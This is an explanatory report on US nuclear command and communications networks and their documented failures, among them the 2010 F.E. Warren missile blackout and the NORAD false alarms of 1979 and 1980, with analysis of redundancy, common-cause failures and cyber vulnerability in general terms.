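# Cyber Vulnerabilities and Documented Failures of Nuclear Command Communications

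## What does a nuclear command network do, and how can it fail?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the collection of sensors, command posts, communication links and procedures through which a country's leaders direct its nuclear forces. In the United States, it connects the president to missile silos, submarines and bombers. Under U.S. Department of Defense policy, only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, so the network has to carry warnings to the president and orders to the crews, even during and after a nuclear attack.

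The US nuclear command network is a collection of separate networks built up over time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, repeats an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) gives "more than 200". Neither identifies who did the counting, so the figures are useful only as an indication of scale. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe how the network was built in stages: radars to detect bombers in the 1950s, radars to detect missiles by 1961, warning satellites in the 1970s, and a last significant upgrade in the 1980s. Separate military communities bought and maintained the parts,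 without anyone designing the network as a whole.

### From a sensor to a silo

If another country launched ballistic missiles at the United States, the first equipment to detect them would be the Space-Based Infrared System, a set of satellites that pick up the heat of rocket engines. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the warning sequence from published documents and interviews with former officials, including General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command. The satellites detect the launch almost at once, and their ground stations alert North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear operations; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Five large ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can pick up a long-range missile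 in mid-flight roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch site.

Sensor detections have to be checked before they become a warning. Satellite ground controllers count about 8,000 infrared events a year and attribute only about 200 to missile launches, according to *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020). The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system sorts these events, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides its work into four steps. Surveillance gathers the sensor reports, and correlation compares them with one another and with intelligence. In the warning step, staff check what their displays show by talking to the sensor sites. Assessment ends when NORAD's commander judges whether an attack on North America is in progress.

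The assessors want two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, because something that fools a heat sensor is unlikely to also produce a matching radar track. This practice is called dual phenomenology.

If confidence is high enough, officers convene an emergency conference by secure line. Kehler described a process that adds progressively more senior people until the president joins; in a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably bring the president in immediately. Blair (2018), a former Minuteman launch officer, reported in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that key advisers often did not get the call in time in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade. Once discussion turns to strike options, the Pentagon center opens a more formal call, the nuclear decision conference.

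A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", that holds the preplanned strike options. To give an order, the president chooses an option and reads out a code from a card, the "biscuit", to prove their identity. The command centers, not the president, hold the codes that unlock the weapons.

The Pentagon center then turns the order into an emergency action message, a short, coded and authenticated text sent to the forces. Press reports cited by Knight-Boyle give its length as about 150 characters, enough for the war plan, the time to fire, the authentication codes and the unlock codes. Preparing and sending it takes a minute or two. It travels by several routes, including telephone lines, radio and a group of hardened satellites called Advanced Extremely High Frequency. If the fixed command centers stop transmitting, two kinds of aircraft can take over.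 The E-4B is a flying command center for the president and the defense secretary. The E-6B relays orders to submarines, bombers and missile crews, and it carries the Airborne Launch Control System, which lets officers on board launch Minuteman missiles by radio.

On the ground, the message reaches the launch control centers, underground posts with a crew of two officers each. The crew opens a safe, takes out a sealed card and compares its codes with those in the message. If they match, the officers enter the plan number, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time. A squadron has five such centers and fifty missiles. Each missile stands alone in an unmanned silo, the launch facility, and a buried web of cable, the Hardened Intersite Cable System, joins all fifty-five sites. One crew's key turn counts as a vote, and two votes out of five launch the missiles. They can leave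 about two minutes after the order arrives. Nobody can call them back. (Submarines need about fifteen minutes to fire, and bombers some eight hours to fly within range.)

The missiles also constantly report their status to the centers over the cable. A crew relies on these routine reports to know that its missiles are still there and under its control.

Missile flight times set the pace of this process. Blair gives thirty minutes for a missile from the far side of the planet and fifteen for one from a nearby submarine. After allowing time for detection, assessment, the conference call and sending the order, the estimates Knight-Boyle collected leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. Blair's figure is six or less. The deadline comes from launch on warning, the option of launching in response to sensor reports, before the attacking warheads arrive and destroy the silos. Blair (2007)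 described the American and Russian command systems as geared to it. A president is free to wait instead, and the National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) traces a long dispute inside government over whether the option strengthens deterrence or risks disaster. Launching on warning leaves less time to discover that the warning is false. Knight-Boyle notes that a president in a hurry could decide before the radar data arrive, and so without the second of the two sensor checks that dual phenomenology requires.

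### Always and never

A nuclear command network must always deliver authorized orders, even when it is damaged, and must never allow an unauthorized order or an accident to fire a weapon. Cortino and Murphy call this the "always/never" requirement. Edelman (2026) calls the two parts positive and negative control in *The Three-Body Problem*.

The two demands conflict in practice. During maintenance, Borja explains, technicians make a missile safer with extra pins and manual switches that physically prevent a launch. If the Air Force left those in place all the time, a team would have to drive to every silo and undo them before a launch, which would take minutes to hours and make a quick response impossible. The voting rule is a similar compromise. It serves "never" by preventing a single crew from launching by itself in the ordinary way, and it serves "always" by allowing a launch even if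 six of a squadron's ten officers refuse. Adding backup routes for genuine orders also creates more routes that have to be guarded against false ones.

Borja uses three terms from computer security to describe what the missile force's network must protect. *Confidentiality* means that data, such as the codes in a crew's safe, stay secret from people with no right to them. *Integrity* means that neither a hacker nor a malfunction alters the data. *Availability* means that authorized users can reach the system when they need it. In 2015, Pentagon testers tried out new terminals, known as FAB-T, that link command posts and aircraft to military satellites. Some nuclear emergency messages never arrived, a failure of availability, and others arrived corrupted, a failure of integrity. The testers traced the problems to the terminals' own hardware and software.

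Losing availability threatens the "always" demand, while losing integrity can threaten either "always" or "never", since a garbled order may go unexecuted and a forged one might be obeyed. Confidentiality matters mostly because stolen codes would make forgery easier.

### Faults, accidents and intrusions

A *fault* is a defect in hardware, software or procedure, such as a loose circuit card or a wrong line of code. An *accident* is an unintended event that causes or could have caused harm, and it can happen even when no part is broken. Borja gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in December 1999 because its software registered turbulence as touchdown and shut off the engines. The software had worked as specified. People can also cause accidents. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and warned the whole state of an incoming missile,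 and the agency took 38 minutes to text a correction.

In an *intrusion*, someone deliberately enters a system without permission in order to read, change or block what is in it. A *suspected intrusion* is a belief that this has happened. It needs a separate term because commanders would act on the belief even if it were wrong.

Equipment faults, human errors and attacks can look identical to a crew in a launch control center. If a missile stops reporting, the cause could be a slipped circuit card, a technician's mistake, a cut cable or an intruder blocking the line. Telling them apart requires equipment logs, an inspection of hardware that may be miles away, and reports on whether other squadrons have the same trouble. A skilled intruder would presumably try to make the attack look like a fault. Engineers can find the cause in days or weeks, but a crew has only its screens and checklists.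 Borja sees the same difficulty higher in the command system, with the infrared satellites, because launch on warning leaves very little time to decide whether a detection is a false alarm, a software problem or a cyberattack. Knight-Boyle asks how people would have interpreted the Hawaii alert if it had gone out during a confrontation with a nuclear-armed adversary. Some might well have suspected an attack on the warning system.

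An *air gap* is the absence of any direct connection between a system and outside networks. It removes the easiest way in, but data still cross it when people load updates and move files. The lack of an internet connection, often cited as reassurance about older nuclear systems, therefore doesn't fully protect them. In 2008 the Pentagon found a computer worm, agent.btz, on both its secret and its top-secret networks. Military officials thought an authorized user had probably plugged in an infected USB stick.

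The *attack surface* of a system is every point where an intruder could put data in or take data out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, defined such points very broadly in a 2018 report on weapons that Borja quotes: "any exchange of information is a potential access point for an adversary". On that definition, an air gap reduces the attack surface but cannot eliminate it. This is a particular problem for a warning network, because its sensors and radio receivers exist to take in signals from outside.

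Redundancy is the main protection against ordinary breakdowns. If one launch control center fails, another can take over its missiles. This works very well if the centers fail independently. If, for illustration, each of five centers has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being out of action on a given day, the chance that all five are out together is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If the centers also share a weakness that has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disabling all five at once, a total loss becomes about a million times more likely, and almost all of the risk comes from that weakness. The loss of several components to one shared cause is called a *common-cause failure*. The Air Force had one in October 2010, when fifty missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all five of their control centers. One analysis traced the fault to a single badly seated circuit card.

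Dual phenomenology, the use of both satellites and radars to detect an attack, applies the same reasoning to warning. Satellites and radars have little in common, so one cause should seldom mislead both. This protects much less against problems in a computer or display that handles reports from both.

### What secrecy hides

The rules of this system are partly secret. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2014) is a public instruction, but its definition of NC3 comes from a secret one, and it lists the network's technical performance criteria as secret too. Some material has its own category, which the U.S. Navy's *Safeguarding Nuclear Command and Control Extremely Sensitive Information* (2023) is meant to protect. Investigations are often classified as well. In 2010, President Obama ordered a study, code-named Red Domino, of the land-based missiles'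 exposure to cyberattack, and its conclusions were still classified when Borja wrote a decade later.

Information about nuclear command can reach the public late. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examined a June 2020 Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, which the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Careful public accounts also disagree on basic facts. Knight-Boyle says the president's briefcase contains communications equipment, while Blair's article says it contains none. Cortino and Murphy say at least one E-4B is in the air at all times, but the U.S. Department of Defense describes an aircraft ready to take off within minutes. The official description is safer to rely on for that point.

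Because of secrecy, nobody outside government can work out how often the network fails. The known failures are the ones that leaked, that an agency chose to release or that were too public to hide. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a particular flaw still exists; Borja points out that a fault found in a system at one time may since have been repaired. Nor can they check an official's assurance that the system is secure. So it matters whether a claim rests on a released document, a test, a named official, an anonymous source or somebody's inference.

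The evidence also comes mainly from the United States. Soofer and Costlow (2022), in *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy*, argue that no other nuclear power is as open about its policy and forces. A longer list of American failures may therefore reflect greater disclosure. There is no publicly confirmed intrusion into a launch system in any country, but that would also be true if a government had kept one secret.

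## Why did fifty missiles lose contact at F.E. Warren in 2010?

The F.E. Warren blackout began early on Saturday, 23 October 2010, and lasted about 45 minutes. It cut off the 319th Missile Squadron's five launch control centers from all fifty of their missiles. A badly seated circuit card in a computer at one center caused the blackout, and it disabled the other four centers as well because all five share a cable.

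### Fifty-five sites on one cable

Atlas and Titan, the missiles before Minuteman, stood next to their control rooms, so engineers could connect them with thick bundles of wire through a few hundred feet of tunnel. Minuteman silos are scattered over open country, far from their crews, and required a cable network, which Adkins, an Air Force major, describes in *ICBM Command and Control*. Four buried cables run outward from each control center like spokes to a ring of cable, and the silos sit on branches off the ring. Other cables connect neighboring centers. The Air Force laid this Hardened Intersite Cable System in the early 1960s, and the three remaining missile bases have 32,443 miles of it in total.

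A crew can monitor and command any of the fifty missiles in its squadron, including the forty that other crews normally look after. Commands travel by flooding, in which every center and silo repeats each command it receives, so copies go down all the available routes at once. If a plow cuts one cable, a copy arrives by another. However, a message for one silo uses capacity on cables across the whole squadron.

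The cable is also very slow. It carries 1,300 bits per second; a 100-megabit home internet connection is about 77,000 times faster. The sites therefore have to take turns transmitting, each in its own time slot. If all 55 shared the capacity equally, each would get about 24 bits per second, enough for three letters of text. If a status report took 120 bits, for example, a full round of reports would take about five seconds (55 × 120 ÷ 1,300).

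If one center loses its place and transmits during the other sites' slots, the signals on the shared wire garble each other. On a flooded network, the interference presumably spreads along the same routes that would carry a good message around a broken cable, whereas a private line between each silo and its crew would limit the damage to that line. One mistimed transmission spoils a single report, but a center that keeps transmitting out of turn can spoil every report, and in the example above each missile would miss more than 500 of them in 45 minutes. Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, the spokesman for Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force, compared the result to fifty people trying to talk on one walkie-talkie frequency, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

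The network is therefore well protected against a cut cable but much less so against a badly timed transmitter. According to Adkins, the Air Force built one version with a second channel, at Grand Forks in North Dakota and in one squadron at Malmstrom in Montana, where it installed a simpler cable and a medium-frequency radio that duplicated the cable's work. A similar radio in Wyoming might have kept some reports coming in, provided the timing fault didn't disrupt it too.

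Encryption couldn't have helped. The original network had none, and no way to authenticate a command either. It relied on the cable's tough casing and on air pumped into it under pressure. Anyone who cut into the cable would let the air out and set off an alarm at the control center, and the crew would send guards to look. (Adkins thought the culprit was more likely to be a farm implement than a spy.)

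In 1974 and 1975, the Air Force gave Minuteman II squadrons a cryptographic system that authenticated commands from the centers and status messages from the silos. A separate upgrade, which began at F.E. Warren in 1973, added full encryption and let crews change a missile's target data remotely. To guard against sabotage, a second center checks the data as the first one sends them, and any mismatch stops the change. The encryption slowed an already slow network. New consoles in the 1990s helped crews monitor their missiles better but did not change the underlying network.

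These measures protect the confidentiality and integrity of the messages, but availability failed in October 2010. A silo can safely reject a garbled command because the command fails the check. However, the check can't recover the lost message or clear the line.

### The night of 23 October

Much of what is known about that night comes from documents that a pressure group, Speaking Truth to Power, obtained from the government. Courthouse News reported that the group sued the Defense Department and two military commands after they failed to answer its requests for records. Its founder, the lawyer Jules Zacher, has published call transcripts, emails and technical reports, which VICE News used for a detailed account in 2017.

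On Friday afternoon, a maintenance worker put a new circuit card into a machine called the weapon system processor. It worked for about ten hours, and then the routine status reports stopped. Just before 2 a.m., a lieutenant at the base called support staff at a remote command center and told them, "we… have no idea what's happening right now". Another officer was shouting orders in the background. The lieutenant swore, promised to call back, and hung up.

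The crews' screens showed every missile as "down", according to Borja, whose study of the missile force's computer security is the fullest scholarly account of the episode. The crews could tell from this status that no valid report was arriving, but not why.

At 3:17 a.m., an officer woke a colonel to report a "black squadron", meaning one that its command center could no longer monitor. The officer began with the good news that "nothing has inadvertently launched and nobody is dead". If the blackout started shortly before the lieutenant's call, the missiles were probably back in contact by the time the colonel answered.

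The sources may disagree about how the officer knew that nothing had launched. Borja credits remote security cameras at the silos. The Pentagon's news story, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), describes "security forces with television cameras" surveying all fifty sites, which could mean that guards carried the cameras. A few years earlier, the Air Force had planned to mount remotely controlled cameras at every silo, but Adkins gives 2014 as the completion date, and only if the project was funded. Whether the cameras were fixed matters because staff can check a fixed camera in minutes, while physically inspecting the sites took several hours, much longer than the blackout.

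The crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the problem, Thomas said. They switched control of all fifty missiles to one center, and soon four of the five centers were back on the network. The Air Force kept the fifth offline so engineers could study it.

Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, told reporters for NBC News' *Glitch disrupts Air Force nuke communications* that the centers' five computers had fallen out of sync. He said the crews had a standard checklist for this, in which everyone shuts down and restarts, and that it took about 45 minutes. He called the procedure "hair-raising and delicate" but said it had never been known to fail. Blair's service in a launch center had ended in 1974, but his estimate fits the length of the outage. The emails, in which one colonel wrote that "the weapon system was kicking our butt", suggest a harder night than Blair described.

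According to the first press report, published in The Atlantic and quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), officials immediately told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff about the failure, and he told the defense secretary. The White House was briefed on Tuesday morning.

### A loose card, twelve years after the first warning

By the following Wednesday, teams from F.E. Warren and from Hill Air Force Base in Utah thought they had found the faulty part, which fit in one hand. Thomas said the cause could be the part itself, how it had been installed or how the system had queried it (Taipei Times, 2010). The Air Force gave crews interim procedures for responding faster if missiles lost contact again.

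The engineers at Hill finished their analysis on 15 November. They found that the card was not fully seated in its slot, and that the bad connection made its center transmit at the wrong times and jam the line. The Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* puts the gap at an eighth of an inch (about 3 millimeters), while VICE News puts it at a sixteenth, though both drew on the investigation's papers. It is not settled whether the worker failed to push the card all the way in or faint vibrations shook it loose afterward.

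The investigators wrote that the scenario "sounded very familiar." On 5 June 1998, the Air Force had briefly lost the ability to monitor a whole squadron while workers were installing new circuit cards in the same type of computer, and it happened again on 28 August. Thomas said similar faults occurred in the late 1990s at Malmstrom and at Minot in North Dakota, presumably the same two. In September 1998, a team at the Air Force's logistics center in Utah reported that a loose card had caused the problem. It recommended changing how technicians installed the cards and exploring a hardware modification.

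One recommendation was to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards after replacing any of them, because a card that isn't fully seated sticks up above its neighbors. The 2010 investigators thought this check "may have prevented the situation completely". They also found that the Air Force had never carried out some of the 1998 recommendations.

The straightedge would have been especially useful in 2010 because the new card worked at first, so a technician who switched the computer on and saw the missiles reporting normally would have had no reason to look further. If the card was already sitting too high, a straightedge could have revealed it ten hours before the blackout. The investigators may have written "may" because the check would have missed a card that vibration moved later.

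In 2011, the Air Force spent over $10 million on a more thorough repair, according to a budget document Borja found. Part of the money went on hardware that pushes the cards fully into place, keeps them there and lets technicians inspect them. The rest paid for new operating software and equipment to detect jamming on the line between the centers. The card hardware addresses the cause that investigators had by then seen three times. Jam detection may be more valuable because it should help with any fault that makes a center transmit out of turn, including faults nobody has seen yet. But it only shortens the search for the center responsible. The sites still share one slow cable and depend on one another's timing, and the Air Force would have to replace the cable network to change that.

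The investigators found no sign of an intrusion. Thomas said four days after the blackout that there was "no indication of intentional or malicious causes", but a spokesman's statement made while the engineers were still working is weak evidence on its own. The engineers' report is much stronger, because it identifies a physical defect that explains the jamming and had caused the same trouble in 1998. Blair, who disputed much of the official account, also accepted the circuit-card explanation. President Obama still ordered the Red Domino study afterwards.

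### Could the president still have launched them?

The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles. *Air Force Lost Some Communication with Nuclear Missiles*, a CNN report by Shaughnessy and Lawrence (2010), quotes a senior defense official as saying, "Any time the president wanted to fire those missiles, he could have." But Blair told NBC News that the missiles were "not launchable" during the blackout. In a 2017 New York Times essay, republished by Asharq Al-Awsat as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, Blair added that the crews could not have detected whether an enemy was trying to launch the missiles.

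The crews on the ground couldn't have launched the missiles, because their launch commands travel over the same cable as the status reports, and the cable was jammed. The official claim therefore depends on the Airborne Launch Control System.

Airborne crews have been ready to launch Minuteman missiles since 1967, according to *ALCS celebrates 50 years* (Kuehn, 2017). Colonel Eric Felt, an Air Force missile official, explained in AFCEA's *Modernizing the Airborne Nuclear Launch System* that with this backup, an enemy would have to destroy 450 silos, rather than just 45 control centers, to cripple the whole force. Each silo has a buried radio antenna to receive commands from the aircraft. When a silo loses contact with its control center, Felt said, it switches to a mode in which it accepts those commands, on the assumption that something has happened to the center.

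In peacetime, the ground crews' centers keep this radio route closed by continuously sending the silos inhibiting commands over the cable. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) mention a "hold-off timer" for the airborne system and forbid crews to let it reach zero without authorization. If the inhibiting commands stop for long enough, the radio route opens. The designers wanted this in a nuclear war, when silence from the ground would probably mean that the crews were dead. In October 2010, a circuit card had cut off the crews while they were still alive.

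An aircraft could have launched the missiles that night only if it had a launch crew aboard and was within radio range of the silos. Blair said that the airborne backup "was not in position". The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that thought the press was exaggerating the episode, similarly wrote in *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* that the airborne command centers could have launched the missiles, but that nobody had made them ready because the country wasn't fighting a nuclear war.

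The two sides mostly disagree about what "could" means. The president could have used the missiles if there was time to send an aircraft, as in a strike planned hours ahead. But an order to launch on warning would have to reach the silos within the half hour or less that an attacking missile takes to arrive, and an aircraft that wasn't already in the area might well have come too late. The official's "any time" was therefore too strong. Still, losing the fifty missiles would hardly have weakened the American deterrent, since they carried about 3 percent of the warheads ready for use, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Blair thought that if an order had come during the blackout, the rest of the force would have carried out the war plan without them.

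A launch from the air would also have required the silos to accept radio commands, which weakens the official reassurance because it would have exposed the missiles to forged orders as well as genuine ones. Borja points out that the jammed centers could no longer send their inhibiting commands. If someone had managed to copy and broadcast the aircraft's launch command, the crews on the ground could not have stopped it. A forger would have needed secret codes as well as a transmitter, and there is no evidence that anyone had them.

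Neither the safety rules nor the published accounts of the blackout give the length of the hold-off timer, so outsiders can't tell whether it ran out within 45 minutes. If it did, an aircraft in range could have launched the missiles, and the crews had lost their means of blocking a false order sent the same way. If it didn't, neither a false order nor a genuine one from an aircraft would have worked until the timer expired. Officials said both that the missiles could be launched throughout the blackout and that there was never any danger of an unauthorized launch. The codes could still have prevented an unauthorized launch, but the ground crews were not in a position to step in.

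Blair's other claim, that the crews couldn't have detected an attempt to launch the missiles, is well supported. Under the 1996 rules, a crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command must immediately try to inhibit it, but those signs reach the crew over the cable. The rules also require a missile that receives a launch command from only one center to wait at least thirty minutes, so that other crews have time to notice the command and cancel it. The blackout lasted 45 minutes, longer than that minimum wait. This doesn't mean that a launch was close, since the jamming would also have blocked a launch command sent over the cable. But during the blackout the crews couldn't watch for unauthorized commands and cancel them, which left the codes and locks in the missiles to prevent a launch.

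Accounts also conflict over whether the Air Force could still detect a break-in at a silo. A spokesman told the Associated Press that it could monitor the missiles' security throughout. The Atlantic's sources said that the alarms that detect intrusion and warhead removal were offline. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that John Noonan, a former launch officer at F.E. Warren, told a panel in Washington that there had been "no security situational awareness" around the fifty missiles. The most likely explanation is that the automatic alarms stopped reporting when the other systems did, while guards and cameras could still watch the sites, though not all fifty at once if the guards had to drive there.

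In 300 shifts of 24 hours each, Noonan had seen even one missile lose contact only "maybe three or four times", or about once every 75 to 100 days on duty.

Noonan and the Federation of American Scientists were both writing while the Senate considered New START, an arms control treaty with Russia. Noonan argued that the missiles' reliability would matter even more if senators ratified the treaty, and the Federation was rebutting people who used the blackout to argue against it. Their involvement in that debate is a reason to trust their facts more than their characterizations of the blackout.

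The 1996 rules are a better guide to how seriously the Air Force took such a condition, because it wrote them long before it had this incident to explain. They required at least two centers to be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. If crews could no longer monitor a silo, a two-person team had to guard it continuously. Someone also had to lock the missile's safety switch by hand or insert its safing pins, unless the missile had already entered a mode in which it couldn't launch. The same applied if no center could block unauthorized airborne access. A later edition was in force by 2010 and may have differed, and the published accounts don't record whether anyone at F.E. Warren started on these steps. Guarding all fifty silos would have required fifty teams, and the crews could monitor the missiles again within the hour.

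## How else have US warning and command networks failed?

At F.E. Warren, the crews could no longer monitor their missiles. Three earlier failures occurred in the part of the network that commanders use to learn whether an attack has begun. In November 1961, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, lost contact with its warning system. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live screens, and in June 1980 a faulty chip put false missile counts into routine messages. Declassified memos and two official investigations document the 1979 and 1980 failures well, but the best source for 1961 is a newspaper story.

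### Backup lines that met at one point

The first American radar built to detect long-range missiles stood at Thule in Greenland. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history, describes two communication routes from Thule to NORAD's headquarters in Colorado Springs. One used 1,950 miles of submarine cable to Newfoundland, then microwave relays through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and continued through Labrador. Fishing trawlers sometimes cut the submarine cables, but they couldn't damage the radio link. Both routes ended in Colorado Springs, though, and SAC's headquarters in Omaha got its radar data from there.

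At 5 a.m. one day in late autumn 1961 (24 November, according to later accounts), lights on a signal board in Omaha indicated a fault in the radar system. The officers knew that an enemy might well start a war by destroying the radars. They tried to check with Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too. In theory this couldn't happen, because every link had backup circuits. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) described these events in the Washington Star about four months later.

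The Berlin crisis was at its height, although intelligence had picked up no Soviet preparations for a strike. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered all the bombers on alert to taxi to their runways with their hydrogen bombs and wait. The lines came back after just over four minutes. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and twelve and a half minutes after Power's order, half of its bomber force was ready to take off.

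Fryklund reported that the failure occurred where the backup lines "all ran together at one point". The Pentagon refused to give the exact cause. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, later attributed the failure to an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado, while in another version a telephone technician was to blame. The Foundation also says that SAC radioed a B-52 flying near Thule, whose crew contacted the radar station and confirmed that it had not been attacked. Fryklund's account doesn't mention the B-52, and in it the matter was settled when the lines came back.

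The officers in Omaha must have seen the silent radars and the dead telephone lines as two separate signs of an attack. If the radar data reached them through Colorado Springs, as Ray describes, a single break explained both losses.

A short formula gives the cost of such a common-cause failure. Suppose two channels fail by themselves with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and a shared cause knocks out both with probability c. Both channels are down if the shared cause strikes or, when it doesn't, if each happens to fail independently:

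P(both fail) = c + (1 − c)p₁p₂

If, for example, p₁ = p₂ = 0.001 and there is no shared cause, the probability that both channels fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If there is a shared cause with probability c = 0.0001, a tenth as likely as an ordinary failure of either channel, the probability of joint failure rises to 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001, or about 0.000101. That is about a hundred times higher. If these figures are fractions of the year, total loss of contact grows from 32 seconds a year to 53 minutes.

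Adding a third line through the same relay station would reduce the total by only about 1 percent, because it shrinks only the second term. Halving c would cut the total almost in half. The military was therefore right to reroute the lines. By April 1962, according to Fryklund, they no longer ran together anywhere.

### A test attack on live screens

By 1979, NORAD had moved its command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, where a set of computers called 427M processed the warning data. On 9 November, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, involving 1,400 missiles according to a National Security Archive document collection.

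According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software on the 427M computers that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. The paper corrects newspaper reports, based on Pentagon briefings, that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the failure. Four months after the event, he still didn't know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

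Someone had designed the false attack to be convincing. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes a pattern of strikes on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles that operators could not mistake for a local malfunction.

During the false alarm, NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. Within a minute, staff at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and reporting no launches, according to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). They could check because some of the sensors were connected to them directly. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, explains that the warning satellites and the newest radars for detecting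 submarine-launched missiles sent data straight to all four main command posts. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which passed on its results.

The senators describe three levels of emergency call: a Missile Display Conference for duty officers, a Threat Assessment Conference for more senior people, and a Missile Attack Conference that includes the president. In November 1979 the officers got as far as a Threat Assessment Conference and, by Brown's account, judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because that figure includes the time until NORAD's formal statement of confidence. Meanwhile, NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president aboard.

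Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered any nuclear forces to a higher state of alert. Brown had an interest in playing the episode down, but his account is the better evidence because he gave it in a secret memo to the president, written within two weeks.

NORAD was running tests on its live system because it had no other system to test on. The National Security Archive found that NORAD officials had recognized the risk and asked for a separate test computer, but didn't get the money. The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, described a program that had been in trouble for a decade. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reported that the program had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, was five years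 behind schedule, and used eight contractors who at one stage answered to four different offices.

The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made this worse in 1970, when they told NORAD to use the standard computers of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, a network meant to serve American commanders everywhere. Those computers were poorly suited to processing data in real time. NORAD spent nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software resources, adapting them, and it put off 49 planned warning functions because the computers lacked capacity. In a June 1981 newspaper story, *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, unnamed officials said that the worldwide system had failed in every military crisis of the previous decade. Documents support GAO's narrower finding that the computers were inadequate for NORAD.

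Brown first forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning. The Air Force then built a separate test center in Colorado Springs for $16 million. Hart and Goldwater noted that officials approved it in less than two months, although the paperwork normally took 12 to 18.

### Twos among the zeros

NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, so one wrong digit could turn a test into a report of an attack.

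In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip in the multiplexer that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, probably because 0 and 2 differ by a single bit in the usual binary codes. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the same screen showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number rose. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the new count as 200. SAC called NORAD, whose officers saw no missiles. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, but six minutes after the first false count it showed 2,020 missiles again. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200. Shortly afterward it showed 220 land-based missiles,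 all of which had supposedly landed.

NORAD's own screens received data that bypassed the multiplexer. Its officers could therefore assure everyone else that there was no attack, but they could not see what their equipment was sending out.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts disbelieved the numbers within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the counts did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different figures. The last two reasons made the false alarm easier to recognize than the one in 1979, which showed a coherent attack.

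The emergency procedures continued anyway. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a Threat Assessment Conference, mainly to end the incident and tell everyone that there was no threat. Under standing procedures, this step required the Pacific Command's flying command post to prepare for takeoff. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way. SAC stood its crews down 33 minutes after the first false count.

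The best-known anecdote about these alarms probably dates from that night. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defense secretary, retold it secondhand sixteen years later in a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at 3 a.m. to a call from his military assistant, William Odom, reporting the launch of 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. June fits better because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and Odom wrote that he had listened to that night's conference call.

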